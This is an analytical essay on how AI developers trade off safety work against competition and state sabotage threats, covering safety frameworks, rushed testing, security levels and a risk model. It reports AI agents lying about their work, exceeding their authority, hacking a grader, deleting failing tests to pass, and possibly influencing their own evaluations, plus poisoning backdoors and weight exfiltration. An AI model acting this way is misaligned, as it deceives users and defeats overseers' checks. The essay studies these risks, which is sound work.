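A developer can also give itself permission in advance to do less safety work. OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, noted that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, admit publicly that it was relaxing its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause.

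Such clauses make some sense, because one company's restraint prevents less harm once a rival has made a dangerous capability available to everyone. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for misalignment, because a second uncontrollable system adds danger whatever the first one does. A clause that depends on a public release would also be hard to apply between secret government projects. Neither side would release its model, so each would have to rely on intelligence estimates of the other's work.

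Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

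In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a published safety roadmap, risk reports, and external reviews with rules on the reviewers' timing and access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was more critical, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

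The new policy removed a rule that would have forced the company to delay its schedule when safeguards weren't ready. It did not shorten any test, and it added several documents that outsiders can read. A company under pressure may find it easier to explain its risks more fully than to promise to stop.

### Testing and outside access in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 5 February 2026, gives an unusually plain account of hurried testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, first got access in late January, less than two weeks before the release. Because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment. More time might not have solved the problem, but Apollo could not find out before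 the release.

In the same card, Anthropic discloses that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model could have used this access to influence its own results. A shortcut like this can make some results less reliable even when developers complete every planned test, so the number of tests completed would not reveal it.

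Governments and accidents slowed some of the year's other projects. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). An incident in July involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack into the system that was grading them.

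OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had learned that isolated computing environments alone could not contain them. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more secure research environments, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning and more alignment research. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involved tools.

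The August announcement also disclosed preliminary evidence that the next model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that additional tests had confirmed this and that the model would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The extra testing took weeks, whereas testing GPT-4 had taken months.

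Amodei wants to solve the problem of late access by putting outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model, so their work would not have to fit into the last two weeks. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have started work. This could make outside evaluation much harder to cut short.

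### Two decisions to hold back

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers accepted delays for the sake of safety while competing hard with each other. Their decisions are the best evidence against the claim that developers in a race always cut safety work.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but was also more deceptive and worse at staying within its authority. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was not reliable enough to release.

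The second fault seems related to the model's main improvement. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful to a customer, except when the agent persists in something the customer didn't want. OpenAI decided to put its effort into the safety of later models instead, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

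OpenAI ran alignment tests on a model it badly wanted to sell. Its researchers raised concerns, and its managers acted on them. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was easier than it might have been. The company already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace breakneck. Another agent that ignored its limits would have been deeply embarrassing after the Hugging Face incident, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Customers would also have noticed the model's faults, since an assistant that lies about its work is a bad product. OpenAI might not have cancelled the model over a fault that customers couldn't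 see.

Anthropic's decision came earlier in a model's development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

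Alongside the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If 100 of them spent the six weeks on safety, they would do more than eleven person-years of work. The company had also paused model launches and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said he would extend the pretraining delay if necessary.

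Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over research, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

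These estimates measure lost speed, and a project can do a lot of extra safety work while losing little speed. This is encouraging for threatened projects, because being careful may slow them less than their leaders assume. But the delay came before training began, when there was no finished model to sell and no launch date to miss. Anthropic might be less willing to wait six weeks if a finished model were ready.

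Some observers doubt how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished training one set of models and be using its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Nobody outside the company can check what it would have done otherwise, but it probably wouldn't have transferred 100 employees just for show.

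### A ranking of what goes first

The record suggests the hypothesis that developers are quickest to cut safety work with four features. It comes last in the schedule, so it loses time when earlier work runs late. It doesn't improve a model's measured performance, so the product looks just as good without it. It is hard to see from outside, and outsiders don't criticize cuts they don't notice. Finally, it deals with problems that take a long time to fix. A test that might find such a problem threatens the launch, so a manager may prefer not to run it.

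The table gives each practice one point for each feature it clearly has and half a point for each it partly has. These points are rough judgements. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that developers cut the practice.

| Practice | Comes last | Doesn't raise scores | Hard to see | Slow to fix | Points | Evidence of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing what tests find | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | Moderate, from press accounts of one company |
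| Outside evaluation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3.5 | Moderate, from evaluators and a system card |
| Alignment tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3.5 | Thin, with a strong counter-example |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 3 | Strong for OpenAI, thin elsewhere |
| Security upgrades | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Thin, with a counter-example |
| Monitoring | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 2.5 | Thin, and OpenAI expanded it in 2026 |
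| Written reports | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | Strong for delays at several developers |

The hypothesis fits the top rows of the table reasonably well. OpenAI's testers complained of too little time for both finding and fixing risks, and METR and Apollo both had less time than they wanted. Dangerous-capability tests also fit, since a developer can list a test in a system card without making clear that it lasted four days instead of four weeks.

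Written reports come last in the ranking, yet developers delayed them more often than any other safety work on the public record. This is partly because anyone can notice a missing report on launch day, while a shortened test stays secret unless someone discloses it. The known cases therefore exaggerate how often developers cut or delay reports compared with less visible work. A developer also loses little by publishing a report a month late, whereas a dangerous-capability test that finishes a month after launch has failed at its main purpose.

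A practice's place in the schedule may matter more than the other three features. If so, a developer could protect safety work just by moving it earlier, as embedded evaluators and Anthropic's delay before pretraining do.

The law has probably made developers less likely to skip reports since 2025. California now requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. GovAI notes that companies' own safety frameworks were a basis for this law and for rules in New York and the European Union. Developers that fail to publish a report can now face a fine as well as criticism. The duty to publish doesn't guarantee that they spent long enough on the tests behind the report.

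Alignment tests also fit the hypothesis poorly. It predicts that a developer in a race would skimp on them, but OpenAI cancelled a release because of them. AI agents now work for long periods without supervision, so lying and overstepping make them worse at the jobs customers want done, and alignment tests have partly become tests of quality. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to look for misbehaviour that customers would notice, but much less reason to look for hidden aims in a model that serves customers well. Apollo ran out of time while checking Opus 4.6 for hidden aims. If hurried developers do cut alignment tests, they probably cut this kind first, but one case is very weak evidence.

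Nearly all the detailed evidence of cuts comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have former staff who speak publicly, attract close attention from journalists and publish long system cards. Developers that disclose less may cut more. The Financial Times's sources were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter. No developer has published a consistent record of the hours its testers spent on each model, which would be the most useful single piece of evidence on the fourth premise.

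### How a fear of attack might change the order

All of this pressure came from competition for customers, investors and prestige. A state that fears sabotage may expect to lose its project, which is a bigger loss than the sales a company misses by launching late. The threat of sabotage could lead developers to make larger cuts to the same safety work, or to cut it in a different order.

Under threat of sabotage, security would probably fare better than alignment work. Better locks and staff checks lower the chance that an attack succeeds, so a threatened government has an immediate reason to fund them even if they delay the model. Monitoring might benefit too, because software that watches for a misbehaving AI can also catch an intruder. Alignment work doesn't stop a saboteur, and it needs some of the same engineers, chips and months. Anthropic used its six weeks for both security and alignment,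 but a threatened state could use the same amount of time for security alone.

Outside evaluation and written reports would probably be cut back more than they are now. Every evaluator with an employee's access is another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit. Commercial developers delay their reports because writing them is tedious and the launch is close. A government that wanted to hide its progress might never publish them, and its reasons for withholding them would sound legitimate.

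A secret project would also face less of the pressure that restrained OpenAI in September, because it has no customers to complain that its model lies and no reporters calling its researchers. But it has no quarterly sales to protect either. The attack-hazard model suggests that its leaders could take six months over a test if they believed that the attack wasn't coming or that their defences would hold.

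Some evidence shows how governments behave when they fear a rival's progress. Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials give up safety rules because they believe any delay helps the other side. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI after supporters warned that the country could otherwise lose the race to China, but the measure never became law. OpenAI made a related argument that year when it warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

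Abiri's examples show that fear of a foreign rival can weaken oversight even without a commercial deadline. But they concern laws and speeches, and companies that wanted lighter rules had their own reasons to encourage the fear. The officials were also afraid of falling behind, which is a reason to spend less on anything slow, including security. A government afraid of sabotage would want to keep at least its security work.

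## Defences against sabotage that also make AI safer

If a threatened government puts security first, the effect on safety depends partly on which defences it chooses. Protecting model weights, checking for tampering and testing backups help against both saboteurs and the project's own mistakes. Thick walls and air defences keep the chips running but don't change the model's behaviour. Other precautions, such as keeping safety researchers away from the system, can make the model more dangerous.

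### Defences that serve both ends

A spy stealing a model and a misaligned model trying to escape both have to get the weights out of the building, usually over a network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the limit were 100 kilobytes a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 231 days, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

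Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat, and think the defences against it substantially overlap with those against foreign states. But their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes among the measures that block harm from the company's own models.

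Checks on code work in a similar way. In the draft standard, the chips that hold the weights run only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. This blocks a hacker's program, and also untested scripts written by an engineer or a misaligned model. Logs of who is using which chips can expose an intruder, or an AI agent that has started a training run nobody asked for.

The draft also sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. It requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, so a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit both. The rule would also stop a manager from copying the weights to a less secure machine to save time, and a model that had manipulated one employee would still need a second employee's approval.

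Two-person approval can cause dangerous delays in an emergency. NIST, the American standards agency whose catalogue of security measures Thiergart and colleagues build on, advises organisations to consider this risk where public safety may need an immediate response. A project could require two people to start a run or copy a model but only one to stop a run, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

Backups help after a defence has failed. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model from which training can continue. A team can go back to a copy from before a saboteur got in, or from before the model developed an unwanted behaviour. The project has to test that the copies work and keep them for long enough. If a saboteur got in ten weeks ago and the project keeps only eight weeks of copies, every copy was made after the tampering.

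### Defences that protect only the project

Hardened buildings and air defences protect chips from missiles, but they don't stop a model from deceiving its users. The same is true of some physical security measures in the draft standard, such as windowless rooms with radio shielding to prevent outsiders from picking up signals leaking from the computers. These measures help safety only indirectly, if they make leaders confident enough to take their time over testing.

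Concealment has the same limited value, provided that regulators and outside testers still know where the site is.

### Security that gets in the way of safety work

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) is about the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These include some of the most valuable secrets in AI, and they are too scattered across code, documents and people's heads to secure fully. An engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation. Telling each employee less is an obvious defence, but safety researchers who don't know how colleagues trained a model may not know which faults to look for. Strict limits on what they are told could leave them as poorly informed about the hazards as the workers at Mayak.

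Even researchers with full access may work more slowly. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires direct access to the weights, so under the draft standard it would have to happen inside a sealed area where nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers often make a small change, look at the result and try again. If each change needs a day of testing and approval, a researcher who used to try twenty variations in a day would need four working weeks to try the same number. Managers could avoid much of this delay by approving a set of tools in advance and letting researchers adjust the settings.

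The limit on outgoing data creates another conflict. If the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, about 400 copies of a model, each writing 40 words a second, would use all of it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving space by removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the sealed area. Safety staff outside would then lose one of their best chances to notice a model planning something it shouldn't. Monitoring could run inside the sealed area instead, but only if the project planned for it when buying the chips.

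A developer can sometimes tighten security and still admit outside testers. Anthropic has been strengthening protection of its model weights while outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei writes that the industry accord the White House announced advocates similar steps for other developers. A state project could vet outside evaluators as it vets its own staff, though a government close to war might refuse to admit them because of the risk.

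Extra copies of the weights increase the risk of theft, and the draft standard would also make it harder to spread the work across sites. It confines each sealed area to one building, and anything too large for the data limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. Strong protection against theft may therefore concentrate the work at one site, where a missile could do the most damage.

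### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the most widely used scale for the security of model weights. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
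|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most moderate-effort attacks by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can carry out over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
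| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

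By late 2026 the leading American developers were still well short of the highest security level. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that the security reviews found the companies could be exposed to catastrophic misuse.

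Other evidence also suggests that AI developers' security is weak. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, reached the company's internal code, and submitted a harmless proposed change as proof. *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, but outsiders cannot easily test it.

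RAND's scale covers only theft, not attacks that corrupt or disable a model, so a developer's rating is an imperfect guide to how well it would resist sabotage. The Hacktron break-in is more direct evidence, because a saboteur who can propose changes to the code needs only one careless reviewer to approve a harmful one.

Several groups want to close the gap before an emergency. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, written by members of the team that developed RAND's scale.

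### A sabotaged training run

A check for tampering can also find an honest mistake. Suppose a developer is training a model to repair faulty software. An automatic grader marks each of the model's attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high marks more likely. A rival state's agent inside the company wants the model to perform badly. On day 12 he changes 1 per cent of the 100,000 stored marks so that some broken programs pass.

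The company runs two integrity checks on day 30. One compares each data file with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. In the other, engineers judge for themselves whether 300 randomly chosen marks are right. If 1 per cent of the marks have been altered, the engineers have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Suppose the company finds nine wrong marks. Three come from a file whose fingerprint has changed, and the logs show which account edited it. The other six come from files that nobody has altered. Each time, the model had deleted a failing test instead of repairing the program, and the company's grader had passed the attempt because no test failed. The model was learning to cheat because of a flaw in the grader, not because of sabotage.

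Reading the marks exposed both the sabotage and the company's own mistake in designing the grader, and the fingerprints then showed which was which. The fingerprints alone could not have exposed the model's cheating, because the grader was working as designed. The team can undo the sabotage by restoring the file and restarting from day 11. It also has to correct the grader and restart this stage of training from the beginning, since the model has been earning marks by cheating from the first day.

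Reading a random sample of the training data is less likely to catch sabotage when the saboteur needs to change very little. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could put a hidden trigger into models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set held 100 million documents, a random sample of 300 would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of the 250. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in an isolated area, with automatic screening and human review of anything suspicious, but they acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect cleverly disguised tampering.

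### Why hidden sabotage is itself a hazard

If nobody had checked, the company would have had a disappointing model and no explanation for it. Its engineers might have trained the model for longer on the false marks, or dropped a safety method that they wrongly blamed for the poor results. Hendrycks and colleagues place covert sabotage well below missile strikes on their ladder of attacks. But a company that doesn't know about the tampering may use the damaged model, whereas a missile strike ends the training.

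Sabotage may do its most lasting damage to the behaviours that matter most for safety. Developers measure a model's abilities constantly, so they are likely to notice a drop in its coding scores and look for the cause. They test much less often whether it obeys an order to stop or reports its own errors honestly. Sabotage meant only to slow the project could therefore leave the model less safe even after developers have restored its abilities.

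Sabotage can also affect the systems that are supposed to give warning. Many developers use AI models to monitor other AI models, and the monitor may have learned from the same corrupted data as the model it checks. In the best-known case of cyber sabotage, the Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. An early version interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, while the operators saw recorded readings from normal operation.

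Once a developer knows that rivals might tamper with its models, it may blame them for faults it caused itself. Complete records make that mistake less likely because they show whether anyone changed the data or code before the fault appeared. A rival that fears an AI accident has reason to prefer methods that delay training but leave the model unchanged, such as cutting a data centre's power.

### Whether good security would end the standoff

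Barnett and Scher think a sabotage standoff needs security strong enough to stop non-state thieves but not rival governments. That is a narrow range on RAND's scale, between SL3, which should stop criminals and terrorists, and SL4, which should stop most operations by states. OpenAI and Anthropic are near the bottom of that range, though nobody seems to have planned it.

AI projects may not be able to keep their security at a level that stops criminals but not states. IFP's proposal warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If criminals can soon do what only states can do today, keeping criminals out will require today's SL4. States would then need better methods to get in, and might not develop these in time.

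Developers also cannot leave a weakness that only responsible governments can use. Barnett and Scher ask how a project could be open to sabotage "by the right actors", and what an acceptable version of rivals putting bombs under each other's data centres would look like, but they don't have an answer.

Deliberately weak security would also make AI less safe. Harjas argues that if China stole an AI system able to do research by itself, American developers would lose the lead that gave them time for alignment work. A country that keeps its security weak to reassure its rival may therefore lose the months it meant to use for testing.

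Even SL5 would not end the standoff completely. It would make spying and covert tampering much harder, but the rival's main threat would then be missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

Part of the answer may be to let rivals monitor the project without giving them inside access. Inspectors could use chip logs to check the size of a training run without seeing the model's weights. Barnett and Scher point to the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries flew reconnaissance planes over each other's territory. They also suggest measures such as dismantling some data centres to lengthen the breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond permitted limits. If breaking out took a year instead of a month, rivals could rely on occasional inspections and would have less need for spies inside the project.

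Under such an agreement, strong security could coexist with mutual deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues already want to protect model weights tightly from rogue groups and to make data centres more transparent. But a government can improve its security alone, while inspections require its rival's consent. If security improves first, the rival loses sight of the project before inspections begin.

### What security takes from safety work

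In the attack-hazard model, the accepted risk of catastrophe depends on the monthly hazard multiplied by the time safety work needs. A defence therefore lowers that risk if it cuts the hazard by a larger factor than it slows safety work.

Suppose better security cuts the hazard from 5 to 2 per cent a month, a factor of two and a half. If the security rules make safety work take twice as long, the accepted risk still falls from 4.6 to 3.9 per cent, but the government spends almost 25 months on safety instead of 11. If safety work takes three times as long, the accepted risk rises to 5.3 per cent.

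Security cannot remove the part of the hazard that comes from a competitor finishing first. If that part is 3 of the 5 percentage points, even perfect security leaves a hazard of 3 per cent. It would then reduce the accepted risk only if it made safety work take less than about 67 per cent longer. Strict security is therefore more worthwhile for a project threatened mainly by sabotage than for one in a close race.

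RAND expects SL4, near the top of its security scale, to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A limit that tight could force managers to choose between giving access to the engineers who keep training running and to the researchers who look for misalignment. Software that lets people study a model without being able to copy it would make that choice easier.

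A project can avoid some of this competition by starting early. Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. Most of that work needs money, builders and chip designers rather than alignment researchers. A government that waits until a rival threatens it cannot recover that time, and will probably take staff from whatever work seems least urgent.

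Managers can also protect safety work by making AI development depend on it. For example, the end of Anthropic's delay before pretraining depends on satisfactory "safety and security progress", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), so better security alone would not be enough for training to begin.

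## Whether sabotage threats raise or lower the overall risk of an AI catastrophe

Haste, secrecy and scattered sites can make an AI project more dangerous, while good security can make it safer. The overall effect of sabotage threats also depends on how many projects they stop and what happens afterwards.

### Four parts of the total risk

Let F be the chance that the targeted project finishes, and p the chance that the finished system causes a catastrophe. Let r be the chance that, after a rival has stopped the project, another project causes a catastrophe instead. Finally, let W be the chance that the threat leads to a catastrophic war. The total risk is then roughly

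F × p + (1 − F) × r + W

The example used to introduce the backfire argument left out r. In that example, a threat cut the project's chance of finishing from 90 to 60 per cent and raised the danger of a finished system from 10 to 12 per cent, so the overall risk fell from 9 to 7.2 per cent. The threat was therefore worth making if it added less than 1.8 percentage points of risk from war. If r is 5 per cent, the overall risk falls only from 9.5 to 9.2 per cent, and the limit drops to 0.3 percentage points.

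Several developers could contribute to r. The saboteur may finish its own AI, a smaller company may catch up, or the government that lost its project may start again in secret, as Iraq did after the attack on Osirak. A saboteur with no close competitor left could test for longer, which would keep r low. But if it expects revenge, it faces its own attack hazard. The surest way to lower r is for the threatening state to stop its own project too.

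### Why a moderate threat can be the most dangerous

The attack-hazard model gives values for F and p. It assumes that a government keeps doing safety work until the risk of an attack in the next month outweighs the benefit of another month's work. The table assumes 12 months of capability work (T = 12) and otherwise uses the same invented values as before. The last column shows the government's expected payoff from continuing, where certain success is worth 1 and losing the project is worth 0.

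| Attack hazard per month | Chance of finishing | Risk from a finished system | Chance of finishing and causing a catastrophe | Value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.69 |
| 2% | 57% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 31% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 13% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 3% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.01 |

The risk from the project rises and then falls as the sabotage threat grows. Under a weak threat, the government tests its system thoroughly and usually finishes it. Under a moderate threat, it hurries but still finishes often enough that the overall risk is higher. Under a severe threat, a finished system is about ten times as dangerous as under a weak one, but very few projects are finished.

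With a hazard of h per month, the average wait for an attack is 1/h months. Strengthening the threat shortens this wait, which raises the risk of catastrophe until the wait equals the length of the whole project, including its safety work, and lowers the risk after that.

This is because a small rise in the hazard, h, has two effects. It makes the project less likely to survive each month, which lowers the risk of catastrophe in proportion to the project's length. It also shortens the safety work, which raises the risk in proportion to 1/h, because the finished system is more dangerous and the rival has fewer months to attack.

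In the example, the effects balance at a hazard of just over 4 per cent a month, where the risk peaks at about 1.5 per cent. At that peak, the project has a 37 per cent chance of finishing, whatever the length of the capability work, the initial danger or the speed of safety research, provided that the government does some safety work. Strengthening a threat therefore starts to reduce the risk only once the threat stops nearly two thirds of projects. A rival that began with a 1 per cent hazard would have to raise it to almost 12 per cent, enough to stop nine projects in ten, just to return the risk to its original level.

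Sabotage threats are worse when they come late in a project. If only three months of capability work remain, the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 per cent at a 1 per cent sabotage hazard, 2.3 per cent at 5 per cent and 1.8 per cent at 20 per cent. Even the 20 per cent hazard leaves twice as much risk as the 1 per cent hazard, because the attacker has so little time to stop the project.

The hump appears only if the government does safety work that a threat could lead it to cut. If a government thinks its AI is harmless and does no safety work, its finished system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whatever the rival does, so a threat can change only the chance of finishing. The risk then falls from 27 per cent at a 1 per cent hazard to 16 per cent at 5 per cent and 3 per cent at 20 per cent. The hump is much higher for a government that does some safety work but believes the initial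 danger is 6 per cent instead of 30. Its risk rises from 4.5 per cent to about 12 per cent, then falls to 3 per cent.

These figures leave out the chance that an attack leads to a catastrophe through war or through whoever finishes next. For the careful government in the table, the 20 per cent threat produces less total risk than the 1 per cent threat only if that chance is below about 0.75 per cent per attack. The limit is about 2.6 per cent for the government that underestimates the danger, and 30 per cent for the one that does no safety work.

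People may disagree about sabotage partly because they disagree about how careful an unthreatened project would be. Someone who expects it to be reckless can accept a considerable risk of war to stop it, while someone who expects it to be fairly careful should accept hardly any.

### When the targeted state would give up

The analysis so far has assumed that the targeted government always carries on. It would give up if complying were worth more than trying, and the value of trying falls from 0.69 to 0.24 to 0.01 as the monthly hazard rises from 1 to 5 to 20 per cent. If a settlement is worth 0.3 to the government, it stops at a hazard of about 4 per cent, close to the most dangerous level. If the settlement is worth only 0.1, it carries on until the hazard reaches about 9 per cent, so the rival has to raise the hazard past the most dangerous level before the government gives in.

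If complying is worth nothing, the government never gives up, because even a slim chance of success is better than none. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a similar objection to MAIM in 2025. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that a state that halts its project loses essentially what it would lose in an attack, so the threat of attack cannot deter it.

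The objection is weaker if an attack destroys more than the project. Suppose the government values stopping voluntarily at 0 and losing the project in an attack at −1, because the attack also kills staff or damages the power grid. At a 5 per cent hazard, continuing then has an expected value of at most about −0.4, so the government would rather stop, even if it gets nothing in return. But attacks that do this much harm are also the most likely to start a war.

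Complying with a sabotage threat can also bring the threatened country some benefit. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis, expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also agree to restrain its own in exchange for an American slowdown. The United States would then give up its chance of winning the race, but it would no longer have to fear losing. An attack alone would not remove that fear.

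In the best case, the sabotage threat is severe, the rival offers a tolerable settlement, and no attack takes place. In the worst case, the threat is just as severe but the targeted state sees no point in complying, and the rival attacks 97 per cent of the time if it isn't bluffing. Whether a severe threat is safer than a moderate one therefore depends heavily on the settlement the rival offers.

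### Projects that are already in a race

The risk that a project causes a catastrophe rises and then falls as its chance of being beaten or attacked grows. A project with a 5 per cent monthly chance of losing to a competitor is already slightly past the peak without any threat of sabotage. If a foreign state adds a 5 per cent monthly chance of attack, the risk from this project falls from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent.

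But the competitor's system may be dangerous as well. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Without sabotage, the competitor finishes first about 69 per cent of the time, and the total risk from the two developers is 8.3 per cent. If the foreign state attacks only the first developer, the competitor finishes first more often and the total rises to 9.7 per cent. If each attack stops both developers, the total falls to 5.3 per cent. These figures again leave out the risks from war and from the saboteur's own AI.

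In a race, the choice of target matters more than the further loss of safety work. Attacking the biggest data centre in a country with several leading companies could give the lead to a less careful company. Stopping all of them would take a much larger attack, which would be more likely to start a war.

### Whether the race or the threat is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from any race to superintelligence, so they reject the comparison between a world with sabotage threats and a world without them. In their view, a country that expected a rival to dominate it would spy, prepare attacks and perhaps start a war even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

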